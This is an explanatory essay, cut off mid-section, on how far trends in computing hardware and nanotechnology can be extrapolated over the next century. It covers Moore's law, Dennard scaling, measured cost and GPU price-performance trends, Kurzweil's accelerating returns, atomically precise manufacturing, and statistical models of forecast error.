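# Computing and nanotechnology over the next century: how far trends can be extrapolated and whether progress has hard limits

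## What is being extrapolated, and what would count as a limit

Computer chips have improved at a roughly constant percentage rate for most of their history. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed the pattern in 1965. Moore's law, as it is usually stated, is that the number of transistors (tiny switches that carry out a chip's logic) on a chip doubles about every two years. Our World in Data finds that this has held for more than fifty years. Some forecasters extend the trend through the coming century. Others expect it to reach physical limits well before then, and a few expect it to speed up because nanotechnology might provide machines that build copies of themselves.

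Forecasters discuss computing and nanotechnology together because devices that keep shrinking eventually reach the scale of single atoms. K. Eric Drexler, the engineer most closely associated with molecular machines, states two relevant maxims in Edge's *Drexler's Law*: physical technology evolves toward limits set by physical law, and technology near those limits must be built with atomic precision. If Drexler is right, how far computing can go depends partly on how well people can position atoms.

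### Doubling times over a century

A quantity grows exponentially when its growth rate at any moment is proportional to its size at that moment. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, writes this as dA/dt = kA, where A is the quantity and k is a constant. The solution is A(t) = A₀e^(kt). An animal population grows this way if births exceed deaths by a constant number per head each year, and so does money at compound interest. The doubling time is ln 2 divided by k, or about 0.69/k, however large the quantity has become. On a logarithmic axis, where each equal step upward is a multiplication by ten, exponential growth makes a straight line, which can be extrapolated by extending it.

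Extending a straight line on a logarithmic chart makes it easy to miss how sensitive the result is to the slope. At a constant rate, the growth factor for a century is the growth factor for a decade raised to the tenth power, so a slight difference in rate that has little effect over ten years can have an enormous effect over a hundred.

| Doubling time | Growth in 10 years | Growth in 100 years |
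|---|---|---|
| 1 year | about 1,000 times | about 10^30 |
| 1.5 years | about 100 times | about 10^20 |
| 2 years | 32 times | about 10^15 |
| 3 years | about 10 times | about 10^10 |

Two forecasters who assume doubling times of eighteen months and three years disagree by a factor of ten about the next decade and by a factor of ten billion about the next century. The literature contains rates across this whole range. In *What's Your Law?*, the inventor and futurist Ray Kurzweil (2004) looked at price-performance, the computing operations per second that one inflation-adjusted dollar buys. He put its doubling time at three years in the early twentieth century, two years around 1950 and about one year by 2004.

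Rounding a growth rate can change a century-long projection greatly. In *Moore's Law, past and future* (2025), the physicist Richard Jones describes computer power from the mid-1980s to the mid-2000s as growing by 50% a year, "doubling every two years". Growth of 50% a year actually doubles a quantity in about 1.7 years. The difference is tolerable for a twenty-year history. Doubling every two years gives about a 1,000-fold increase over that period, while growth of 50% a year gives about 3,300-fold. Over a century, the two results differ by a factor of about 360.

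We can also use the same arithmetic to estimate when a trend would reach a given ceiling. If the doubling time is two years, growth by one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) takes about 3.3 doublings, or 6.6 years. A century at that pace needs fifteen orders of magnitude of room, so any lower ceiling would stop the trend before the century ends. A ceiling six orders of magnitude above the present level would stop it in about forty years.

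Growth usually slows before it reaches a ceiling. Ord gives the standard equation for this, dA/dt = kA − kA²/K, whose solution is an S-shaped logistic curve that levels off at K. While A is small compared with K, the last term is negligible and the curve is almost exactly exponential. When the quantity is three doublings below its ceiling, its growth rate has fallen by an eighth, so a doubling time that began at two years has lengthened to about 2.3. That change is easy to miss in noisy data, so a straight line on a logarithmic chart is weak evidence about how much further the quantity can grow.

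Growth can also be faster than exponential. If the doubling time keeps shrinking, as it does in Kurzweil's figures, the line on the logarithmic chart bends upward. Ord's simplest version of such growth is dA/dt = kA^r with r greater than 1. A then becomes infinite at a finite date, though Ord expects some neglected factor to take over before any real process gets that far.

### Three senses of Moore's law

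People use "Moore's law" for several different quantities, and Jones separates three.

Moore's law is, strictly, a prediction about how many transistors manufacturers will fit on one integrated circuit. Jones regards it less as a law than as an organising principle for an industry and its supply chain, and as self-fulfilling, because firms that expected the next doubling invested to meet it. Jones concludes that it no longer works this way. Transistor density has risen much more slowly since 2020.

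People also use "Moore's law" more loosely to mean that computing power grows exponentially while its cost falls. For decades, computing power rose with the transistor count because smaller transistors were also faster. This relation, called Dennard scaling, broke down in the mid-2000s, when chips could no longer get rid of the heat. Computing power has kept rising, but more of the gain now comes from software, chips that specialise in one kind of arithmetic, and better ways of packaging several chips together. Jones suspects that these methods will bring diminishing returns, and counts buying ever more chips as linear growth. Still, Moore's law in the stricter sense can have ended even though computers keep getting more powerful.

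In its broadest use, Moore's law stands for technology in general, on the assumption that all of it is accelerating. Jones thinks this use is unhelpful because at any given time some technologies are speeding up while others stagnate or even go backwards. Transistor counts are evidence about transistors, so extending the trend to medicine or energy needs a separate argument.

Technical papers also differ on what Moore's law describes. In *Fundamental Limits to Moore's Law*, the electrical engineer Suhas Kumar (2015) applies the law to the number of transistors on a circuit and asks how small an electronic switch can be. In *Ultimate physical limits to computation*, the physicist Seth Lloyd applies it to how much information computers can process and how fast, and asks what any physical system could achieve, whatever it is made of. Kumar expects switches to reach their limits within decades,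 which is compatible with Lloyd's limits because those apply to physical systems in general and are so far off that they hardly constrain computing this century.

### Two meanings of nanotechnology

With "nanotechnology" the confusion is worse, since one of the things the word refers to exists and the other is a proposal.

The US National Nanotechnology Initiative's *About Nanotechnology* defines the existing kind of nanotechnology as the understanding and control of matter at dimensions of about 1 to 100 nanometres (billionths of a metre). At that scale some materials become stronger, conduct heat better or react more readily than they do in bulk. This kind of nanotechnology includes carbon nanotubes and present-day chips. In the generation of chips that manufacturers called 22 nanometres, the insulating layer inside a transistor was about half a nanometre, or a few atoms, thick, according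 to the computer scientist Igor Markov's *Limits on Fundamental Limits to Computation* (2014).

Chip makers do not place each atom individually. They deposit layers of material and pattern them with light, and Markov notes that stray variation in the atoms makes every transistor slightly different from its neighbours. Manufacturers now sell a "2 nm" process, but Jones explains that the names of chip generations stopped matching the real dimensions of the circuit years ago and are best read as marketing.

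The proposed kind of nanotechnology is atomically precise manufacturing, which would build objects with every atom in a specified place. Its central process is mechanosynthesis, in which a machine would hold reactive molecules and bring them together at a chosen spot to form a chemical bond, instead of leaving them to meet by chance in a solution. An assembler is a molecular machine that would do this under programmed control, and a replicator is any machine, or system of machines, that makes copies of itself. *Risks from Atomically Precise Manufacturing* (2015), by the grant-maker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), reports little consensus on whether the idea is feasible and separates two versions of it. Drexler's 1986 book *Engines of Creation* described small mobile assemblers. The later version has fixed arrays of molecular devices inside a factory that might fit on a desk, and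 Drexler considers the case for it stronger.

In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, Drexler attributes the muddle to people seeking money for research on nanomaterials, who took over the word "nanotechnology" after it had meant the atomically precise kind in the 1990s. Whether or not that complaint is fair, a thriving market in nanomaterials is no evidence that assemblers are possible, because nanomaterials would work just as well if assemblers were impossible.

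### Hard limits and practical limits

A hard limit is one that follows from physical law, so no design can exceed it. The speed of light is the clearest example. A chip that runs at 5 gigahertz completes a clock cycle in 200 trillionths of a second. Light travels about six centimetres in that time, so no signal can travel further within one cycle, whatever the chip's material or layout.

A practical limit comes from cost, materials or a particular technology, and another technology may overcome it. Chip makers met such a limit in printing circuits, because light of a given wavelength cannot be focused to an arbitrarily small spot. With the best lenses, the smallest feature should measure the wavelength divided by about 2.8, or 69 nanometres for the 193-nanometre lasers the industry used. Manufacturers still produced the 45-nanometre generation and several later ones with the same lasers.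 Markov describes how they lit the mask (the stencil for the circuit) at an angle and shifted its edges so that the blurred image had the shape they wanted. Around 2020 they moved to light with a wavelength of 13.5 nanometres.

Markov rightly classifies the diffraction of light as a fundamental limit, since no law of optics was overturned. The inference from that law to a limit on chips failed because it assumed that a mask must look like the pattern it prints. Many supposed hard limits combine a law of physics with an assumption about method, and the assumption is the place to look for a way around the limit.

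The Landauer limit is conditional in a similar way. It is the least heat that a computer must release when it erases one bit of information, about 3 × 10^-21 joules at room temperature. It applies to every machine that erases bits, but not to reversible computing, which would avoid erasing them.

Some limits are undisputed but too distant to affect a forecast for the next century. Markov interprets Lloyd's bound as allowing Moore's law to continue for about 150 years. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) uses the same work to derive a limit in the year 2250, assuming a doubling every eighteen months. Both dates fall outside the coming century. When Markov wrote, the semiconductor industry's own roadmap projected only ten to twenty more years, partly for economic reasons. Other limits apply only to a single technology. *Limits to the Energy Efficiency of CMOS Microprocessors*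 (2023) estimates that chips using CMOS, the transistor technology in nearly all present chips, could become roughly two hundred times more energy-efficient. At one doubling every two years, they would reach that limit in about fifteen years. Whether computing as a whole would then stop improving depends on whether engineers have another technology ready.

### Three claims about the century

One claim is that the exponential trend continues because new technologies keep replacing exhausted ones. Kurzweil, its best-known proponent, describes the long trend as a series of S-curves, each for a different way of building computers.

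The opposing claim is that growth will run into limits before the century is over. Kumar (2015) expected the scaling of electronic devices to continue for another thirty to forty years. In *Links between Entropy, Complexity, and the Technological Singularity*, the forecaster Theodore Modis (2024) makes the much broader claim that technological and social change as a whole follows a single S-curve and has already reached its midpoint. *Making AI Inevitable* (2025), a history of long-range technology forecasting, attributes nearly all of the rivalry between Kurzweil and Modis to their choice of curve, and adds that faith in S-curves needs as much scrutiny as faith in exponentials.

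Kurzweil and Jones disagree about whether a new technology can be counted on to take over when an old one stops improving. The slowdown of today's chips does little to settle this, because both accept that individual technologies run out. Kurzweil expected the shrinking of transistors to end, and Jones, who is far more sceptical about acceleration, agrees that no single technology improves exponentially for ever. Relevant evidence would have to show whether replacements exist, how much room they have to improve and whether they arrive in time.

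The remaining claim is that replicating machines would make the curve steeper. Drexler's calculations include production systems that double their own capital stock in under 10^4 seconds (less than three hours). At a fixed doubling time, the stock of factories would grow very fast but still exponentially. Computers could improve at a similar pace only if people or machines designed better ones just as quickly, and Drexler himself expects design to be the bottleneck.

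## The measured record of computing hardware

Researchers have measured computing hardware by the number of transistors that fit on a chip, the speed of a single processor, and the amount of calculation per dollar and per unit of energy. All of these have improved enormously since the 1940s, but at different rates and in different years, so any extrapolation depends on the measure and period chosen.

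### Moore's two forecasts

Gordon Moore's first forecast rested on five data points. In 1965 Moore directed research at Fairchild Semiconductor, an early chip maker, and wanted to know how many components per chip would minimize the cost of each one. A chip with few components wastes money on packaging, while a chip with very many is more likely to contain a defect. According to the Computer History Museum's *1965*, Moore drew a line through the lowest-cost component counts for 1959 to 1964, which doubled every year, and extended it to 65,000 components in 1975, a thousandfold increase in ten years.

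In *Cramming more components onto integrated circuits*, Moore gave an economic reason to expect such chips: the cost per component was falling as chips held more components. The Semiconductor History Museum of Japan's *Moore's Law proposed* reproduces the central passage, in which Moore calls the longer-term rate of increase "a bit more uncertain" but sees no reason for it to change much for at least ten years.

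In 1975 Moore lengthened his estimate of the doubling time, but accounts of the new figure differ. *Two Centuries of Productivity Growth in Computing* (Nordhaus, 2007) gives 18 months, while *The Law of Accelerating Returns* (Kurzweil, 2001) gives 24. Transistor counts fit 24 months much better. According to *Accounting for Growth in the Information Age*, the first logic chip had 2,300 transistors in 1971 and Intel's Pentium 4 had 42 million in 2000, which works out to one doubling every 2.05 years. Doubling every 18 months would have given the Pentium 4 about 1.5 billion.

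The same source puts this growth at 34% a year, although a quantity that doubles every two years grows by 41% a year. Economists often report logarithmic rates, which treat growth as compounding continuously. A logarithmic rate of 34% equals ordinary growth of about 40% a year, since e^0.34 is about 1.40. The gap widens for faster growth, and a logarithmic rate of 69% means doubling every year, or ordinary growth of 100%. Some of the disagreement between published growth rates for computing comes only from this difference in how growth is reported.

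### Two centuries of computing cost

Nordhaus collected prices and performance for 253 devices, from hand calculation to the personal computers of 2006. The unit of performance is the speed of a person who can add two five-digit numbers in seven seconds and multiply them in 80. No single measure suits both an adding machine and a modern computer, so Nordhaus linked several: speed of addition for machines up to about 1944, formulas that combine speed with memory for early computers, and standard suites of programs for recent ones.

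Linking tests in this way could let small errors build up into a large one. As a check, a colleague of Nordhaus ran a trillion additions and 100 billion multiplications on a Dell computer. It was about 470 billion times as fast as hand calculation. That is about 15% above the linked index's estimate of 410 billion, a small difference after growth of more than eleven orders of magnitude.

Calculating machines gave people only a modest advantage before the Second World War. The Burroughs company reported in 1909 that its adding machine was six times as fast as a trained clerk. In a 1946 contest in Tokyo, an abacus champion beat the US Army's best operator of an electric calculator at addition. Nordhaus estimates that progress in computing before the 1940s was around 3% a year, about the same as in the economy as a whole.

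The trend then broke sharply. A statistical test puts the most likely year at 1944, although the data cannot separate it clearly from the years on either side. Nordhaus's estimates for the calculation that an inflation-adjusted dollar buys, converted to ordinary yearly growth, are:

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| 1945–1955 | 57% | 1.5 years |
| 1955–1965 | 53% | 1.6 years |
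| 1965–1975 | 44% | 1.9 years |
| 1975–1985 | 24% | 3.2 years |
| 1985–1995 | 110% | 0.9 years |
| 1995–2006 | 84% | 1.1 years |

Growth was very fast in every period by the standards of any other industry, but it was far from steady. The doubling time was more than three times as long in the worst decade as in the best. Nordhaus looked for the cause of a slowdown in the 1960s and 1970s but did not find it.

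The series is weakest before 1945. Nordhaus found data on 32 technologies from before 1940 but considered only 12 of them reasonably reliable. Estimates for the same early machine can differ by a factor of three. An error of that size hardly affects the total gain, since computing became about seven trillion times cheaper between 1850 and 2006, but it matters a good deal to the shape of the early curve, because the whole gain from a skilled clerk to the calculators of the 1930s was only about tenfold.

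### Dennard scaling

For about thirty years, chip makers could make transistors smaller, faster and more economical at once. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, and several colleagues explained why in 1974. The power a switching transistor uses is roughly P = CV²f, where C is its capacitance (how much charge it holds per volt), V is the voltage and f is how often it switches per second.

Suppose a new generation of chips divides every length in the transistor, and the voltage, by 1.4. Each transistor takes up half the area, so twice as many fit. Its capacitance falls by a factor of 1.4, and it can switch 1.4 times as often. The energy for one switch, CV², falls by a factor of 1.4 cubed, or about 2.8. With 1.4 times as many switches per second, each transistor uses half as much power. Twice as many transistors at half the power produce the same heat per square millimetre, so the chip can do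 2.8 times as much switching without running hotter.

Dennard scaling failed because the voltage could not keep falling. A transistor leaks a little current even when it is switched off. To keep a transistor fast at a lower voltage, designers must lower the threshold voltage at which it turns on, and the leakage grows about tenfold each time that threshold drops by 60 to 100 millivolts. By the mid-2000s leakage was using so much power that designers largely stopped reducing the voltage. With the voltage fixed, the energy for one switch falls by a factor of only 1.4 each generation. If the clock also runs 1.4 times as fast, each transistor uses as much power as before, and the heat per square millimetre doubles because twice as many transistors fit in the same area.

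In response, manufacturers stopped raising clock speeds. Coyle and Hampton (2023), in *Twenty-first century progress in computing*, date the end of Dennard scaling to about 2004 and the stall in clock speeds to about 2006. Transistors kept shrinking, however. Jones, in *Moore's Law, past and future*, estimates the smallest area a transistor can occupy from the spacing of its wires and gates, and finds that density doubled every 2.2 years from 1994 to 2002. The pace then slowed slightly. A 2012 design change, which stood the transistor's channel on edge like a fin, kept density rising for most of another decade.

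Performance growth slowed most in single processors. Farsight's *The End of Moore's Law* puts their growth at 52% a year from 1986 to 2001, which is a more than 500-fold rise over fifteen years, and at 3.5% a year by 2018. Performance doubles in 1.7 years at the earlier rate and in twenty years at the later one. Farsight gives no source for these figures, but the standard tests that Coyle and Hampton use also show that the speed of single tasks grew more slowly after 2005.

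Chip makers used the extra transistors to put several processors, or cores, on each chip. This speeds up a program only when its work can be divided among the cores. If a tenth of the work must happen in sequence, even an unlimited number of cores cannot make the program more than ten times as fast. Coyle and Hampton find that throughput, the number of tasks a machine completes in a given time, kept improving at about its old rate until 2015, well after gains in the speed of a single task had slowed.

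Coyle and Hampton extend Nordhaus's work to 2022, but they price only processors, not whole computers. They report growth rates in base-10 logarithms. Converted to ordinary percentages, their rates show that the amount of computation a dollar buys grew by 57% a year from 2000 to 2005, 23% a year from 2005 to 2015, and about 3% a year from 2015 to 2022, which they report as 1.4%. Their abstract places the slowdown in the mid-2010s "but not earlier", which is hard to reconcile with the fall from 57% to 23% after 2005.

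The 3% is an average of four tests with widely different results. Performance per dollar rose 10% to 12% a year on the two tests of throughput, but fell each year on one test of single-task speed. Coyle and Hampton suggest that growing demand from AI for that kind of processor may explain the fall. Most of the machines in their sample are servers, so the trend may differ for home computers and phones.

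The energy researcher Jonathan Koomey and colleagues reported in 2011 that computing's energy efficiency, measured in calculations per kilowatt-hour, had doubled about every 1.6 years since the 1940s, a trend now called Koomey's law. Since the trend began with vacuum tubes, Dennard scaling can explain only its later part. A 2019 analysis by Sun and colleagues of over 4,000 graphics chips, cited by the research group Epoch AI, found slower growth, with FLOP per joule (arithmetic operations per unit of energy) doubling every three to four years. The end of Dennard scaling should slow efficiency gains, but we cannot attribute the whole difference to it because the two studies cover different machines.

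### Graphics and AI chips

A graphics processing unit, or GPU, performs the same arithmetic on many numbers at once. Manufacturers designed GPUs to draw images for games, but the chips also suit neural networks, the systems behind most current AI, because most of a neural network's computation is multiplying large tables of numbers. This work divides easily among thousands of small processors, so GPUs gain much more from extra transistors than a single processor does.

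In an early study of 470 GPUs released between 2006 and 2021, Epoch AI found that price-performance doubled every 2.46 years (95% confidence interval 2.24 to 2.72 years). Jensen Huang, the head of the chip designer Nvidia, had claimed that GPUs improve 25-fold every five years, or double every 1.1 years. Epoch AI found that this "Huang's law" greatly overstated the trend.

Coyle and Hampton analysed the same GPU data but allowed the growth rate to change in 2015. They found growth of about 39% a year before 2015 and 21% after it, or doubling times of 2.1 and 3.7 years. A single straight line through all the data averages over that slowdown, so extending it from 2021 would have assumed faster growth than the most recent chips supported.

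Progress then seems to have picked up. Epoch AI estimated in 2026 that the performance buyers got per dollar spent on AI chips grew about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, doubling every 1.7 years. The estimate covers 24 chips, weighted by how much buyers spent on each. It rests on only twelve quarters of data, so the 90% confidence interval is wide, from 36% to 66% a year.

Growth within those three years was very uneven. Price-performance rose by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers moved to Nvidia's new Blackwell chips. A study that ended in mid-2024 would have found very little growth. A longer comparison supports the higher figure, though it uses only two products. Nvidia's GB300, which started shipping in 2025, offers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as the P100 of 2016, which also implies a doubling about every 1.7 years.

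The difference between the old 2.46 years and the new 1.7 is not a reliable measure of how much progress has accelerated. The older study counts every model equally, however few people bought it, and measures performance in operations on 32-bit numbers. The newer one follows spending and uses a different measure of performance.

### How the metric changes the rate

Computers store a number as a string of binary digits, or bits, and a longer string gives more precision. Neural networks work well with less precise numbers, so designers have moved from 32 bits to 16, then to 8 and even 4. Circuits for shorter numbers are smaller and use less energy, so a chip can usually do at least twice as many operations each time the length halves. Going from 32 bits to 4 takes three halvings, which would add about 23% a year to the growth in operations per second if spread over ten years. Little further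 gain would be possible after that, because a number cannot be shorter than one bit.

Epoch AI's newer metric removes this effect by multiplying the number of operations by the number of bits in each. A chip that replaces 16-bit operations with twice as many 8-bit ones scores the same. The metric is sensible for comparing hardware across generations, but it understates the gain to someone whose neural network runs just as well on 8 bits.

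Specialised circuits have a similar effect. An ordinary processor spends much of its energy fetching instructions and moving data, whereas a circuit built only to multiply tables of numbers can avoid most of that overhead. Jones notes that only a fraction of the improvement in Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of 2022, came from smaller transistors, and that much of the rest came from better ways of representing numbers and doing arithmetic on them. The measured rate of progress therefore depends heavily on the number format and the type of circuit. A 2019 study by Bergal, cited by Epoch AI, put the doubling time of GPU price-performance at 4.4 years for 32-bit operations, 3.0 years for 16-bit operations, and 1.8 years for 16-bit operations in circuits that multiply and add in one step. Epoch AI distrusts the fastest figure because it rests on nine data points.

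The measured rate of improvement also depends on which machines a researcher includes. In Epoch AI's older study, the price-performance of GPUs used by AI researchers doubled every 2.07 years, faster than average, but this may be partly because laboratories were buying better models. For the chips with the best price-performance in each month, the doubling time was 2.95 years. Coyle and Hampton combined GPUs with ordinary processors, and had to guess how much computing runs on GPUs. Price-performance grew by 4% a year after 2015 if GPUs made up 5% of the total by 2022, and by 21% a year if they made up 50%.

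The measured rate of improvement can depend on the test used, even when the machines are identical. Nordhaus compared two popular tests on the same 30 personal computers sold over eleven months. One showed improvement of 27% a year and the other 46%, and the tests' publishers could not explain the difference.

Epoch AI prices Nvidia's chips at their sale price, which includes a large profit margin, but prices Google's and Amazon's at what those companies pay their manufacturing partners. This makes the Google and Amazon chips look better value than they would be to an outside buyer. Price-performance can also rise when a seller cuts its margin, without any change in the technology.

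The speed of the largest supercomputer is a poor measure of technological progress, because a bigger budget raises it directly. Nordhaus reports that the top machine's speed grew by 87% a year from 1993 to 2006, when the record holder had 131,072 processors. A standard IBM supercomputer of the period cost about 34 times as much per calculation as a personal computer.

### The law of accelerating returns

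Kurzweil explains the long trend with the law of accelerating returns, which holds that each computing technology follows its own S-curve. When one approaches its limit, inventors turn to another, and the combined trend keeps rising. Kurzweil counts five technologies so far: electromechanical calculators, relays (electrically operated switches), vacuum tubes, separate transistors and integrated circuits.

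The law also requires the growth rate itself to rise, and Kurzweil explains why with a small mathematical model. Let V be the computing power that a dollar buys and W the knowledge of how to build computers. Kurzweil assumes that V is proportional to W, and that W grows at a rate proportional to V because engineers use today's computers to design tomorrow's. This gives dW/dt = cW, which is ordinary exponential growth. He then adds N, total spending on computing, which itself grows exponentially, and assumes that W grows at a rate proportional to NV, so the equation becomes dW/dt = cNW. The growth rate, cN, now rises exponentially, so the doubling time keeps shrinking.

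A crucial assumption is that c stays constant, meaning that a given amount of computing always raises knowledge by the same percentage, however many of the easier improvements engineers have already made. If ideas become harder to find, c falls, and growing budgets may only hold the growth rate steady.

Kurzweil's formula for the twentieth-century data is

calculations per second per $1,000 = 10^(6 × 3.4^((year − 1900)/100) − 11).

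The formula gives growth of about 14 orders of magnitude between 1900 and 2000, and about 49 between 2000 and 2100. Even doubling every year would produce only 30 in a century. The formula puts the doubling time in the early 2020s at about eleven months. Epoch AI's estimate for AI chips is nearly twice as long, and Coyle and Hampton's figures for 2015 to 2022 are several times longer still. For the years after 2000, Kurzweil switches to a less demanding kind of calculation, the kind that neural networks use, and credits it with a hundredfold advantage. That raises the curve once but does not shorten the doubling time afterwards. So the claim that the growth rate keeps rising does not fit the recent data, although exponential growth at a slower rate still might.

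The succession of technologies is better documented. Nordhaus's independent data include relay machines from 1939 to 1944, vacuum tubes from 1942 to 1961, transistors from 1956 to 1979 and microprocessors from 1971 onwards. Each new technology was in use before the old one disappeared, much as Kurzweil describes.

But all four changes began within about thirty years, and computing has now relied on integrated circuits for more than fifty. Nordhaus points out that the extraordinary gains of the three decades before 2006 came from improving one technology, microprocessors descended from the 2,300-transistor chip of 1971, which ran stored programs as computers had since the 1940s. Those three decades include the fastest decade in the series, 1985 to 1995. For most of the modern record, then, growth came from one unusually long S-curve, and the four earlier changes are a small sample from which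 to predict the next.

A defender of Kurzweil could reply that integrated circuits contain shorter S-curves. Fin-shaped transistors replaced flat ones when the flat ones could shrink no further, and GPUs kept improving after ordinary processors slowed. This reading of the history is reasonable, but it makes the law harder to test, because someone who can decide afterwards what counts as a new technology can nearly always find one.

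In the 2001 essay, Kurzweil expected transistors to stop shrinking by 2019 and three-dimensional circuits, perhaps built from carbon nanotubes, to take over. The date was a fairly good guess, since Jones finds that density has levelled off markedly since about 2020. Manufacturers now stack memory circuits, and Farsight mentions chips with 128 layers or more. But these circuits are still made from silicon, and processors are harder to stack because they produce more heat. Jones adds that the success of present chip technology has crowded out alternatives, some of which might have had significant advantages. If that is right, a replacement may not be ready when the industry needs it.

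Kurzweil's price-performance curve is also based on 49 "famous" calculators and computers, and a machine may well be famous because it was unusually good. Nordhaus's larger collection confirms rapid growth after 1945. But where Kurzweil has computing per dollar doubling every three years from 1910 to 1950, Nordhaus finds very slow progress for most of that time and then a sudden break in the trend. Drawing a smooth curve through the periods before and after the break makes a single jump look like gradual acceleration.

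Kurzweil (2005), in *The Singularity Is Near*, extends the argument beyond computing with a chart of milestones from the origin of life to the World Wide Web. The chart plots how long ago each event happened against the time until the next one, on two logarithmic axes, and the points fall near a straight line. Kurzweil takes this as evidence of continual acceleration. He responds to the objection that he picked the events himself by citing fifteen lists from different sources, including the *Encyclopaedia Britannica* and the American Museum of Natural History, which he says show the same pattern.

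That reply addresses one person's bias but not a bias that all the compilers share. People remember recent history in more detail than distant history. A historian might list events from 100, 300, 900 and 2,700 years ago simply because older periods blur together. The gap between each event and the next is always two-thirds of the event's age, so the points would form a straight line on Kurzweil's chart even if nothing had sped up. Fifteen historians with the same habit would each produce a straight line.

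Modis compiled two of the fifteen lists and grouped the events on the lists into 28 "canonical milestones", which Kurzweil reproduces as further support. Modis expects a single S-curve, while Kurzweil expects an exponential from much the same history. The two curves look alike until growth slows, so these milestones cannot show which forecast is right.

Critics also object that exponential growth always runs out of resources, as when rabbits reach a new continent and eat all the food. Kurzweil answers that technology's main resources are human ingenuity and the tools from each previous stage, neither of which gets used up, and that limits on matter and energy will not constrain growth this century. Better tools help engineers look for a replacement technology, but whether one exists at an affordable price depends on physics and manufacturing.

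Computing per dollar rose at least eightfold in each of the six decades after 1945, through several changes of technology, and it is still rising quickly for AI chips. However, the rate has varied too much to give a single figure for extrapolation. If the pace of 1985 to 1995 lasted a century, computing per dollar would grow by 32 orders of magnitude, compared with about nine at the pace of 1975 to 1985.

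## How well trend forecasts have done

Computing's growth rate has varied so much that forecasters need to know how far off a simple extrapolation is likely to be. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, tested this on 53 technologies by hiding the later part of each record, extending the earlier part and comparing the result with what happened. Prices fell by anywhere from about 3% a year for Japanese beer to 57% a year for DNA sequencing.

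### A random walk with drift

The usual way to extend a trend is to draw the best straight line through the prices on a logarithmic chart. This treats every departure from the line as temporary. If a product is unusually expensive this year, the forecaster expects its price to return to the line. Farmer and Lafond assume instead that such surprises last. If y(t) is the natural logarithm of a product's cost in year t, their model is

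y(t) = y(t − 1) + μ + n(t).

Here μ, the drift, is the average yearly change, which is negative for a falling cost. The term n(t) is a random shock with an average of zero and a standard deviation of K. A shortage that raises the price by 20% this year also raises the expected price in every later year by 20%. Statisticians call this process a random walk with drift.

To forecast the cost h years ahead, the forecaster adds h times the estimated drift to the logarithm of the latest price. With m yearly changes, the estimated drift is the last logarithm minus the first, divided by m. The prices in between affect only the estimate of K.

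Such a forecast can go wrong for two reasons. Each of the next h years brings a new shock, and independent shocks add a variance of K² each, or K²h in total. The forecaster has also estimated the drift from a limited history. That estimate has a variance of K²/m, and projecting it h years ahead multiplies the variance by h². The variance of the forecast error is therefore

K²(h + h²/m).

Farmer and Lafond tested this formula by hindcasting, which means forecasting from a past date without using later data. For each technology, they picked a year, used only the six most recent prices (so m = 5), and forecast the cost in every later year of the record, up to twenty years ahead. They then moved forward one year at a time and repeated the process, producing 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's estimated K so that they could pool errors from steady and erratic technologies.

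The errors grew with the horizon in roughly the way the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as they should have been. Farmer and Lafond attribute the excess to autocorrelation: a year in which costs fall unusually fast tends to come before another such year. They replace n(t) with v(t) + θv(t − 1), where the v terms are independent shocks and θ is the share of last year's shock that carries over. The variance of the forecast error becomes

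K²[−2θ + (1 + 2(m − 1)θ/m + θ²)(h + h²/m)] / (1 + θ²).

If θ is zero, this reduces to the simpler formula. A θ of 0.63 best reproduces the observed errors and makes the variance about 1.9 times as large when both the record and the horizon are long.

That value may be unreliable. When Farmer and Lafond estimate θ from the price series themselves, they get an average of only about 0.25, which their tests reject as too low to explain the forecast errors. The higher value may include the effect of something else that makes the forecasts worse, such as trends that change speed. Farmer and Lafond acknowledge that their series are too short to tell whether the model is correctly specified.

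The test supports the width of the error bars, but it doesn't show that the forecasts are accurate. Solar panels, for example, had become about 10% cheaper each year since 1980, yet the model, using 33 years of price changes, gave a 5% chance that panels in 2030 would cost at least as much as in 2013. Beyond eleven years, costs tended to fall slightly more slowly than forecast, although few of the series are long enough to test this well.

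### A century-long forecast from fifty years of data

Transistors are the natural example for computing. In Farmer and Lafond's 38 years of data, their cost has a drift of −0.50 a year, so it halves every 1.4 years, and K is 0.24. Suppose a forecaster had fifty years of equally good data and wanted to predict the cost a century later.

The central forecast is that transistors become e^50, or about 5 × 10^21, times cheaper. New shocks over the century contribute 100K² to the variance, and the error in the drift contributes (100²/50)K², or 200K². Correcting for autocorrelation raises the total from 300K² to about 564K². With K = 0.24, the standard deviation is 0.24 × √564, or 5.7 in natural logarithms, about 2.5 orders of magnitude. The 95% range is therefore roughly 17 to 27 orders of magnitude of improvement.

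| Years ahead | Variance from new shocks | Variance from error in the drift | 95% range around the central forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10K² | 2K² | a factor of 9 either way |
| 50 | 50K² | 50K² | a factor of about 630 either way |
| 100 | 100K² | 200K² | a factor of about 70,000 either way |

The variances in the table leave out the correction for autocorrelation, but the ranges include it. In a ten-year forecast, most of the uncertainty comes from future events, and the rest comes from error in the estimated drift. At fifty years, the length of the record, the two sources are equal, and beyond that the error in the drift is larger. Only a longer record can reduce that error. The standard error of the drift is K/√m, where m is the length of the record in years, so halving it would take 200 years of data.

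The range also depends heavily on the technology. Farmer and Lafond find that costs that fall faster tend to be noisier. For DRAM, the main kind of computer memory, K is 0.38, and the same calculation forecasts that costs will fall by about 20 orders of magnitude, with a 95% range from 12 to 27.

Even these ranges are probably too narrow, because the calculation assumes that the true drift stays constant for 150 years. If the drift changes, errors can grow faster than the formula implies. In Nordhaus's history of computing, for example, computing per dollar improved by around 3% a year before the 1940s. A forecaster who extended that rate from 1945 would have expected about a sixfold improvement by 2006. Compounding Nordhaus's growth rates for the period gives an improvement of roughly three trillion times. Farmer and Lafond cite his work when they suggest that a constant exponential rate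 may describe computing reasonably well only over spans of fifty years or less.

The data for the 53 technologies include breaks in trend, so the hindcasts reflect them. But the main test only covers forecasts up to twenty years ahead. The formula's success in that test is good evidence for a ten-year forecast of chip costs and much weaker evidence for a hundred-year one.

### Forecasting from production instead of time

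A forecaster can also predict cost from production. Wright's law, from a 1936 study of aircraft manufacture, holds that cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production doubles. The idea is that manufacturers learn by making things, so a product that nobody makes should not get cheaper just because time passes.

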